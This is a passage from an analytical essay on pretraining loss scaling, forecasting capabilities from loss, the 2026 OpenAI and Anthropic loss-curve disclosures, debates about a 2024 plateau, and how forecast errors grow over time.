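| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 17 billion parameters |
| Score plotted against | Loss | Compute, at 20 tokens per parameter |
| Test | Does the curve have a regular shape? | How far off is a forecast for larger runs? |
| Result | Regular on 18 tasks (39%) | Average error of 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score |

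Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6e21 FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The relative error ranged from 0.6 per cent on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 13.4 per cent on LBPP, a programming test. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 2.0 per cent, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 6.4 and 6.7 per cent. Krajewski and colleagues think the second step amplifies errors from the first.

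I see little real conflict between the two studies. Lourie and colleagues count a curve that jumps as irregular, while Krajewski and colleagues' formula can fit some of those curves. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the recipe and data mixture fixed, used fewer tasks and left out every run that scored less than five percentage points above chance. Leaving out those runs matters most for forecasting. Du and colleagues' models stayed at chance on some tasks, including GSM8K, until their loss fell to a certain level. Krajewski and colleagues' formula forecast GSM8K performance with an error of 9.7 per cent, but only from runs that could already solve some of the problems.

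The Apple result is good evidence that a developer can forecast how an existing ability will improve over a roughly sevenfold increase in compute, which takes about 14 months at the current growth rate, but it is not evidence about abilities that have yet to appear. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts become reliable only above an amount of compute that differs by task. Their models trained only on web text stayed at chance on code and mathematics.

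The formula also cannot predict where a score will level off. It assumes that unlimited compute would bring a perfect score, so it would predict improvement beyond 80 per cent even if that were the real ceiling. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling for tests that contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions.

### Loss levels and abilities at OpenAI

Pachocki's November 2026 post for OpenAI is the best-known attempt to match loss with abilities at the frontier. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff explaining that they measure loss on the company's own code because they know it is not public, so a model cannot have learned it from the web.

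| Loss on OpenAI's code | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model he does not name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Further transformative capabilities, which he cannot name |

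Converted to perplexity, the fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 is a change from guessing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to guessing among 2.1. A move from conversation to research mathematics can't be inferred from those two numbers. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. The table therefore records what happened but gives no rule for filling in the last row.

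Pachocki believes that falling loss largely explains the models' abilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts his account of events but doubts that it shows cause and effect. He asks how much of the correlation comes from everything improving over time. Between GPT-3.5 and the 2026 models, OpenAI also changed its training data, its post-training and the way its models reason before answering. If all of these improved together, almost any ability would correlate with falling loss.

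The mathematics pairing is the strongest of the four. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs started after it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Because the kind of test stayed the same while the model changed, this is better evidence than matching loss levels with abilities in hindsight. But the new model may also have had better post-training, and this is only one case.

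Du and colleagues kept the data and architecture fixed, varied the model size and the amount of training, and found that models with equal loss did equally well. This partly supports Pachocki. It makes it plausible that loss summarises what a base model has learned, but it does not show that loss alone explains differences between models whose data and post-training also differ.

Microsoft's MAI-2 Base may allow a better test. According to thezvi, it has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and uses the same tokenizer. If the two models differed widely in ability after equally good post-training, that would be strong evidence against Pachocki's reading. Similar ability despite their different training data would strongly support it.

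### How post-training loosens the link

OpenAI's figures include a long period in which capabilities improved but loss barely changed. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A change of tokenizer between the two models may hide some improvement in the base model, but GPT-5.2 was so much more capable that the main point probably holds.

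Reasoning at length improves a model's answers without lowering its loss, because engineers measure loss by having the base model predict existing text one token at a time, with no opportunity to work anything out in between. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and each step makes the next one easier to predict. Reinforcement learning trains it to use those steps well. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of his measure, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the same problem.

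Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only brings out existing ones. One way to investigate is with pass@k, which counts the problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise its success rate on the first attempt from 2 to 50 per cent, which looks like a new ability to anyone who tries the model only once. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that base models often catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts.

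This makes coverage important, meaning the range of problems that the base model has at least some chance of answering well. Imagine two base models that both score 10 per cent on their first attempt. The first solves every problem one time in ten, while the second always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. With 50 attempts per problem, the first would solve over 99 per cent and the second would still solve 10 per cent. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur, so it has far more problems to learn from with the first model. *Primitives and Paths* cites evidence that coverage, and not loss alone, affects how well later methods can recover good answers.

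Other experiments support this. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints and found that those with higher pass@k before it generally had higher pass@k after it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), which used more than a million GPU hours, found that scores after fine-tuning were often misleading predictors of performance after reinforcement learning. Pass@k with many attempts and loss on held-out reasoning examples were better predictors.

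Loss can still predict capabilities well if everything else is held constant. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pre-training loss predicted the share of puzzles the models solved on the first attempt. Models with more pre-training also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters showed a similar pattern in mathematics.

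The chess result is encouraging, but chess is an easy case. The models were small, and their loss was measured on chess games, which are very close to the final task. OpenAI's test set is code, and many of the abilities Pachocki lists have little to do with code. Even in chess, the forecast also requires knowing the amount of reinforcement learning, which the pre-training ladder does not provide.

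Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose as budgets grew, from 5 to 32 per cent for their 20-million-parameter model. More pre-training still helped, but beyond a certain point the same compute helped more in post-training. A developer might therefore stop expanding pre-training long before the loss curve flattens.

The gain from post-training depends on what the base model saw in pre-training, so a forecaster cannot add a fixed amount to the score implied by the loss. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning helped most when the base model had already seen a modest number of difficult problems. In that case, the share of the hardest problems solved within 128 attempts rose by over 22 percentage points. The gain was much smaller when pre-training had already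 covered most of the material.

### Small gains near the floor

As loss approaches its floor, each further gain is smaller but may be worth more. Sinha and colleagues' formula for tasks that a single mistake ruins shows how, if we suppose that the chance of a mistake at each step is proportional to the reducible loss. Take again the imaginary model with a floor of 1.69 and 0.20 nats of reducible loss, and let it start with a 1 per cent chance of error per step. The length of task it can finish half the time then grows as follows:

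| Compute | Total loss | Gain in loss from the last tenfold | Error per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.890 | | 1.00% | 69 |
| 10× | 1.830 | 0.060 | 0.70% | 99 |
| 100× | 1.788 | 0.042 | 0.49% | 141 |
| 1,000× | 1.759 | 0.029 | 0.34% | 202 |

The improvement in loss halves over the table, while the gain in task length roughly doubles, from 30 steps to 61. Someone who tracked only the loss would think pre-training was slowing down, even though the gains in task length were growing. This is one way Pachocki could be right that smaller improvements in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the loss floor.

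The result depends on the assumed link between errors and reducible loss, which nobody has established for language models. The last improvements in prediction might instead come from things of little use in most tasks, such as guessing which of two synonyms a writer chose. Capabilities could then level off before the loss does. Henighan and colleagues' image models kept getting better at classification near their loss floor, which is evidence for the more optimistic view, but only for small images and after fine-tuning.

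A forecaster would also need to know the floor. If it were 1.64 instead of 1.69, the same four losses would imply that errors shrink more slowly, and the last model would complete about 146 steps instead of 202.

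## The plateau announced in 2024 and the loss curves published in 2026

In late 2024, many reporters and several prominent researchers concluded that pre-training had reached its limit or soon would. They relied mostly on product launches and leaks, because the leading developers kept their loss curves secret. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in 2026, so we can now check whether those conclusions were right.

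### The case for a plateau

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, an article from December 2024, reports that for about a year the leading laboratories had released small and mid-sized models that did surprisingly well, but no large model that was dramatically better than the best before it. Google's last large model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, was a year old. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its family, for "later this year", and then removed those words from its website.

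The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessors by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic was behind schedule on Opus.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, told a research conference in December 2024 that pre-training in its current form would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had already argued in *AI Scaling Myths* (2024) that scaling laws predict perplexity rather than the abilities users care about. They also expected price competition to push developers towards smaller models. Sara Hooker later argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2026) that the link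 between training compute and performance has become very uncertain, since small models now often beat much larger ones.

The idea soon reached people who write about regulation. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) wrote that growing evidence suggested pre-training "may be hitting a wall". He warned that the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were about to pass or revise laws that largely assumed the opposite.

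OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Many users found it only a little better than GPT-4o, although it cost fifteen times as much per output token. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from its API. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether OpenAI still believed in scale.

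### The replies at the time

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis explained the missing models differently, in an account that Understanding AI found illuminating. It claimed that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model performed as well as expected from scaling. The firm said that Anthropic, instead of selling the model, used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's answers during reinforcement learning.

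Prices make this plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a developer can transfer most of a large model's abilities to a model that costs a fifth as much to use, it has little reason to sell the large one. But SemiAnalysis published no loss measurements, and a developer might also use a disappointing model to improve a smaller one.

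Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, disputed the plateau claim when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. He wrote that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any his team had seen, credited it to better pre-training as well as better post-training, and said he saw no limit ahead. Google didn't publish a loss either, so outsiders had to choose between his account and those of insiders who had reported disappointing results.

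### OpenAI's losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models and an unreleased model on a fixed set of its own code. The table combines the figures OpenAI states in words with those in two Chinese accounts of Kaplan's reply, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative") and 机器之心's. The last column shows scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

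| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | |

From GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, the loss hardly changed, except for GPT-4.5. It then fell steeply. OpenAI attributes most of the fall to research and compute, and a smaller part to automation.

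The flat stretch in the loss curve may reflect OpenAI reusing a base model rather than a plateau in pre-training. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI built o1 by further training GPT-4o's base model. Reusing a base model gives the same loss again, whatever a larger pre-training run would have achieved. During that stretch OpenAI put much of its effort into reinforcement learning, and the capability score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 while the loss fell by 0.002.

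GPT-4.5, the one clearly larger model in the flat stretch, had a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5's loss was about the same as GPT-4.5's. So the first part of the 2026 drop only brought OpenAI's main product line to a loss the company had already reached by February 2025.

Other measures of progress also show no pause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Capabilities accelerated despite the flat stretch in pre-training, so neither capabilities nor loss was a reliable guide to the other.

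### Microsoft's and Anthropic's losses

Microsoft's loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base is directly comparable with OpenAI's figures because the test code and the tokenizer are the same. A second company had therefore reached a loss well below the level where OpenAI's models had stayed for almost three years.

Anthropic followed on 4 December, when Kaplan published the losses of its models since Claude 1. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, passes on Kaplan's warning that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units. One can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, so Anthropic's much lower numbers do not mean that its models predict text better. 机器之心 reports these values from Kaplan's charts:

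| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's data | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
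| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's curve also has a flat stretch, but a much shorter one. Its loss fell by about a tenth between March 2023 and June 2024, while OpenAI's barely changed after GPT-4. Anthropic's loss then stayed at 0.279 for three releases over eight months, and the reports of a general slowdown appeared in the middle of that period. Claude 3.5 Opus is not among the models 机器之心 lists, so SemiAnalysis's account of it remains unconfirmed.

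Because the units differ, it is fairer to compare percentage falls. The rates for OpenAI below come from the two slopes fitted by Cotra and Denain, 0.022 and 0.156 a year, and those for Anthropic from the table above:

| Series | Annual fall in the earlier period | Annual fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, released models | about 2% | about 18% |
| Anthropic, released models | about 6% | about 12% |
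| Anthropic, ending with the unreleased November model | about 6% | about 17% |

The earlier period runs from 2022 to early 2026 for OpenAI, and from March 2023 to February 2025 for Anthropic. 机器之心 describes a sharp downward turn in Anthropic's loss in 2026. The turn appears even among released models alone, whose loss fell about twice as fast as before, and including the unreleased model makes it steeper. Part of that extra steepness may arise because developers can date an unreleased model by when they finished it, while a released model is dated by its launch, which may come months later. Both laboratories progressed faster in 2026, but OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration partly reflects how little its loss had fallen before.

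### A forecast made at the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, a forecaster using OpenAI's series to predict the loss in November 2026 could have assumed no change from GPT-5.2, continued the old trend from GPT-5.2, or continued it from GPT-4.5, the best model up to then. The model OpenAI released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761.

| Forecast | Predicted loss | Error |
|---|---|---|
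| No change from GPT-5.2 | about 0.91 | 20% too high |
| Old trend, continued from GPT-5.2 | about 0.89 | 17% too high |
| Old trend, continued from GPT-4.5 | about 0.84 | 10% too high |

A forecaster who continued the trend from GPT-5.2 would have expected loss to fall by about 0.02, but it fell by about 0.15, from 0.91 to 0.761. At the old rate, that fall would have taken OpenAI almost seven years, so the forecaster would have expected GPT-6.2 Astra's loss in about 2032. By comparison, Gadre and colleagues' ladder predicted loss to within 0.7 per cent.

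The forecast would still have been wrong with wider error bars. The largest departure from the flat stretch had been 0.028, for GPT-4.5. If the forecaster had allowed for a departure three times as large, the lower end of the range would still have been about 0.81.

Estimating the floor would have failed too. Suppose the forecaster guessed that GPT-4.5 used the same recipe as GPT-4o with ten times the compute, and assumed, as Hoffmann and colleagues' law implies, that each tenfold increase removes 30 per cent of the reducible loss. The fall of 0.028 would then imply that GPT-4o had 0.093 of reducible loss, putting the floor at 0.811. Less than a year later, OpenAI released a model 0.05 below that estimate. A guess of three times the compute would have put the floor at about 0.725, just under the loss of the unreleased November model.

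A forecaster could just as easily have made the opposite mistake in 2023, when the two latest models in the series were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the loss had fallen by 0.08 in a year or less. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected a loss of 0.69 or lower by the end of 2025, when OpenAI's best model had a loss of 0.876.

This test is somewhat unfair to OpenAI's own forecasters, who had small runs with the new recipes as well as a list of past losses. It applies better to outsiders, who had no losses before November 2026. The test shows that almost three years of nearly flat results can precede a steep fall, but it covers only one laboratory and one turning point, so we cannot use it to estimate how often trends in loss break.

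### Which limit each claim was about

People who announced a plateau were often talking about different things, and the curves bear on only some of them:

| Claim | Kind of limit | What the curves add |
|---|---|---|
| Orion improved less than earlier generations had | Capabilities | The fall in loss was also smaller |
| A new Gemini disappointed Google, and Opus was late | Products and schedules | Nothing |
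| There is only one internet (Sutskever) | Supply of text | Little |
| Lower perplexity is not the same as greater ability (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Link between loss and abilities | Some support |
| Pre-training may be hitting a wall (Caputo) | Further gains from pre-training | Evidence against a limit at the 2024 level |

The Information's report that Orion was a smaller improvement holds up well. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by about 0.03 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Readers were wrong to conclude from the smaller drop that scaling was approaching a limit, since returns diminish all along a power law.

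Narayanan and Kapoor's point also still holds. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the capability index. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one. If Kaplan is right, even a permanently flat loss curve would not establish a limit on capabilities.

Sutskever's claim is harder to judge, because the curves do not show how much text the models used or how much of it other models had written. He also predicted that pre-training as people then knew it would end, and a developer that lowers its loss with new methods and synthetic data has arguably confirmed this. Others drew a stronger claim from his talk, that the shortage of text had already stopped progress, and the falling loss is evidence against it.

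Kaplan, at Anthropic, shared Hooker's doubt that training compute is a good guide to performance, even though his company's models were improving quickly at the time.

### Doubts about the curves

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts it, but concedes that it is possible and that OpenAI says it held back only a small amount of code for the test. A small test set makes each loss less certain. But every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually hard or easy sample would raise or lower all the losses together and could not by itself produce a flat stretch followed by a fall.

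A more specific problem is that OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o onwards, and may not have corrected for the switch. If the new one splits the same code into fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. With 3 per cent fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.877 in GPT-4's units, and most of the improvement between the two models would not show on the chart. This could make the beginning of the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it would not explain why o3 hardly improved on GPT-4o, or why the loss fell in 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that laboratories report bits per byte in future, a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer.

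Testing on code could exaggerate the 2026 fall in loss. Adding more code to the training mixture lowers a model's loss on code more than its loss on other text. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its oldest models, whose loss on code it considers a poor proxy for their general abilities. If earlier OpenAI models wrote part of the test code, later models trained on similar output might also have unusually low loss on it. OpenAI could address both doubts by publishing losses on several kinds of text.

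According to 机器之心, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss was falling about four to ten times faster after early 2026, but found no comparable acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This fits the idea that some of the fall is specific to code. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI's earlier gains came from reinforcement learning, which raises the index without changing the loss. Under that explanation, pre-training then began to contribute more, so the loss fell faster without a matching jump in the index.

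The other measurements make it unlikely that OpenAI's seven-fold acceleration is purely an artefact. Microsoft trained its own model and reached 0.819, and Anthropic also saw loss fall, measured on different data. Together these results are good evidence that base models improved substantially in 2026, though neither proves that the seven-fold figure is accurate.

Future loss curves may be less trustworthy than those published in 2026. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Because nobody knows how low loss can go, nobody can say whether a given limit would leave most of the remaining headroom unused or almost none. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) think this uncertainty affects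 only when to apply a limit, and they want a slowdown now in any case.

Once a limit depends on loss, developers have a reason to report a high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give the example of a capable model that can never produce the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives some of the actual tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that, but Kaplan lists methods that are harder to detect, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training or adding a second training objective. He argues that these do the developer almost no harm, since customers do not pay for low loss and later reinforcement learning can make up the difference. A flat loss curve published under such a limit would therefore be weak evidence of a plateau.

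### The missing axis

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees OpenAI's chart as confirmation of what he had said for a year, that pre-training kept improving while reinforcement learning got the attention. OpenAI and Anthropic both plot loss against dates, and he would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead.

This gap matters more for headroom than any of the doubts about measurement. A headroom forecast has to estimate how much another tenfold increase in compute would help. Between two dates, a developer may have used more compute, found a better recipe or both. A flat stretch could mean that larger runs had stopped helping, or that the developer had not tried any.

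A rough calculation shows how much the missing numbers matter. Suppose that OpenAI had kept GPT-4o's recipe and lowered the loss from 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 with compute alone. Suppose also that every tenfold increase removes 30 per cent of the reducible loss, although nobody outside OpenAI knows the rate for its code. The compute required depends on the floor:

| Assumed floor | Compute needed with the old recipe | Reducible loss left after GPT-6.2 Astra | Gain from the next tenfold increase |
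|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 17× | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| 0.60 | 60× | 0.161 | 0.048 |
| 0.70 | 2,400× | 0.061 | 0.018 |

About two and a half years separate the two models. If compute grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for frontier training, it would have grown about 56-fold in that time. With a floor of 0.60, that growth could explain nearly the whole fall in loss without any better methods. With a floor of 0.70, better methods would have to have lowered the loss as much as a further fortyfold increase in compute. OpenAI's chart would look the same in both cases, but the next tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss more than twice as much with the lower floor. With the higher floor, it would lower the loss by less than 0.02 nats, so OpenAI would already be on a plateau by the definition used earlier for the two invented curves.

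Anthropic has disclosed slightly more, saying that most of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Epoch AI expects a run of 2e29 FLOP, 2,000 times as large as a 1e26 run, to be feasible by 2030. Anthropic evidently lowered its loss with far less compute than that, but its curve does not show how much further a larger run with the same recipe would have lowered it.

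Outsiders would learn more about this from the losses of two models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute than from the whole dated series. Developers produce many such pairs when they train a series of smaller models before each large run, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published only the losses of their main models.

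## How forecast errors grow beyond a few months

OpenAI's loss fell far below its old trend in 2026, and a curve fitted to the earlier models did not predict the drop. Long forecasts also go wrong even when a trend continues, because small surprises add up from year to year and nobody knows the average rate of progress exactly. Older technologies have long enough records to show how fast these errors grow.

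### Errors on a trend that holds

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses yearly cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen and tested forecasts for the other 53. For each one, they went back to a past date, estimated the trend from the years before it, used that trend to forecast later costs, and compared the forecast with the actual costs. Forecasting up to 20 years ahead gave them 6,391 tests.

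Their model treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is the surprise in year t. Each surprise permanently shifts the level from which the next year starts. In the usual alternative, costs scatter around a fixed line and a surprise has no lasting effect. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially over short horizons. It also seems more natural for pre-training, since a laboratory that finds a better recipe keeps using it.

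To forecast τ years ahead, one averages the last m yearly changes and multiplies by τ. If K is the standard deviation of one year's surprise, τ new surprises contribute a variance of K²τ. The estimated average has a variance of K²/m, which becomes K²τ²/m after multiplying by τ. So

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The forecaster also has to estimate K, for which Farmer and Lafond multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This correction is the same at every horizon. With m = 6, which takes seven yearly figures, the errors grow as follows:

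| Horizon | New surprises, τ | Misjudged rate, τ²/6 | Typical error, four months = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.33 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| 3 years | 3.00 | 1.50 | 3.6 |
| 6 years | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.8 |

The misjudged rate causes only 5 per cent of the variance after four months, but a third after three years and half after six. (The four-month row stretches the formula a little, because the tests used whole years.)

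The size of the error depends on K. For transistors, K was 0.24, so a typical cost forecast would be off by a factor of 1.2 after four months and 1.9 after three years. For DNA sequencing, with a K of 0.83, the factors would be 1.9 and 9.7. In general, the faster a technology improved, the larger its surprises were. DNA sequencing improved the fastest in the set, with costs falling by a factor of about 2.3 a year. By most estimates of effective compute, language models improve faster than that, so they lie outside the range Farmer and Lafond tested.

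The formula probably understates the errors for pre-training. Farmer and Lafond found that surprises tended to persist, with one unusually good year following another. Setting θ, the parameter for this effect, to 0.5 in their extended formula raises the typical three-year error by another 22 per cent. They also used each technology's whole record to decide which ones were improving, which excluded nuclear power because its cost rose. Someone forecasting pre-training does not yet know whether it will resemble transistors or nuclear power.

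They did find that breaks in a trend were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That conclusion is fair for costs over decades, and it is the best evidence here that fitted trends deserve some trust.

Replacing dates with a measure of effort does not appear to avoid the problem. Wright's law does this by relating cost to the total number of units produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared it with forecasting from dates and found that the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

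### What a misjudged growth rate does

Suppose that one forecaster expects effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) to grow threefold a year, while another expects tenfold. Let both use the earlier invented curve 1, L = 1.7 + C^-0.15, and start at C = 10,000:

| Horizon | Growth at 3× a year | Growth at 10× a year | Ratio | Loss at 3× | Loss at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4× | 2.2× | 1.5 | 1.938 | 1.924 |
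| 1 year | 3× | 10× | 3.3 | 1.913 | 1.878 |
| 3 years | 27× | 1,000× | 37 | 1.853 | 1.789 |

The power law turns a large disagreement about compute into a small one about loss. After three years, the forecasters' compute estimates differ by a factor of 37, but their loss estimates differ by only 0.064 nats. Their disagreement about headroom is proportionally larger, because the first expects 0.153 nats of reducible loss to remain and the second expects 0.089.

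The forecasters may also disagree about the curve. If the second forecaster thinks curve 2, which has a floor of 1.5, is correct, their predictions differ by 0.022 nats after four months and 0.136 nats after three years.

A range of 3 to 10 is not extreme. Published estimates of algorithmic progress alone, before counting any growth in hardware, are about 3, about 6 and 16 to 60 times a year. They measure different things:

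| Estimate per year | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 3× | How much less training compute later models need to reach the same loss |
| About 6× | How much less they need to reach the same score on a combined scale of benchmarks |
| 16× to 60× | How fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it |

The highest estimate describes how quickly followers catch up. A follower can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which makes an existing capability easy to copy but does less to help the leader go further. The middle estimate includes improvements that raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss. The lowest estimate is therefore the natural starting point for a forecast of pre-training loss, while the highest suits a forecast of when smaller developers will match today's best models. Confusing the two causes an error that grows with the length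 of the forecast. Growth rates of 3 and 60 times a year give results that differ by a factor of 2.7 after four months and 8,000 after three years.

### Changes that no past trend contains

A new training method can change the rate of progress. Forecasters often see that this could happen but can't say when. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged in its 2025 essay *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 would need a fairly large trend-breaking breakthrough. Within about a year, several groups that follow the field closely considered such automation in 2027 likely or nearly as likely as not.

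Developers can also move compute between pre-training and other uses. If a company's total compute grows fourfold in a year while the share for pre-training falls from 60 to 30 per cent, its pre-training compute only doubles. The loss would then fall more slowly, even with the same scaling law and supply of chips. If the company reversed the decision a year later, pre-training compute would jump.

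A decision to pause has a similar effect. Larsen and colleagues point out that a cap on pre-training loss would leave companies free to keep improving their algorithms, and the unused improvements would accumulate. Once the cap ended, or a company broke it, progress could quickly return close to the original trend. For example, if hardware gets four times better and algorithms three times better during a one-year pause, the first run afterwards can use 12 times the effective compute of the last run before it. A forecast that ignored the pause would be too optimistic while it lasted, and restarting the old trend from the paused level would make the forecast too pessimistic afterwards.

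A cap might not limit capabilities for long either. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap.

Calls for a slowdown are a poor guide to when one will happen. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked the industry to slow its improvement of AI capabilities. Outside researchers were measuring progress at his own company at the time and found it was about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

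### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress is hardest to forecast when each gain in capability brings the next one sooner, as may happen if AI systems help to build better AI systems. Pachocki of OpenAI suggests that an "avalanche" of pre-training advances could come as soon as 2027. He bases this on how suddenly the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, and he thinks deep learning could change as abruptly because its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He also concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A proof can be checked within hours, whereas a new training recipe has to work in a large run.

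METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produced the most detailed evidence on this question. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

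The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the report as saying that scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

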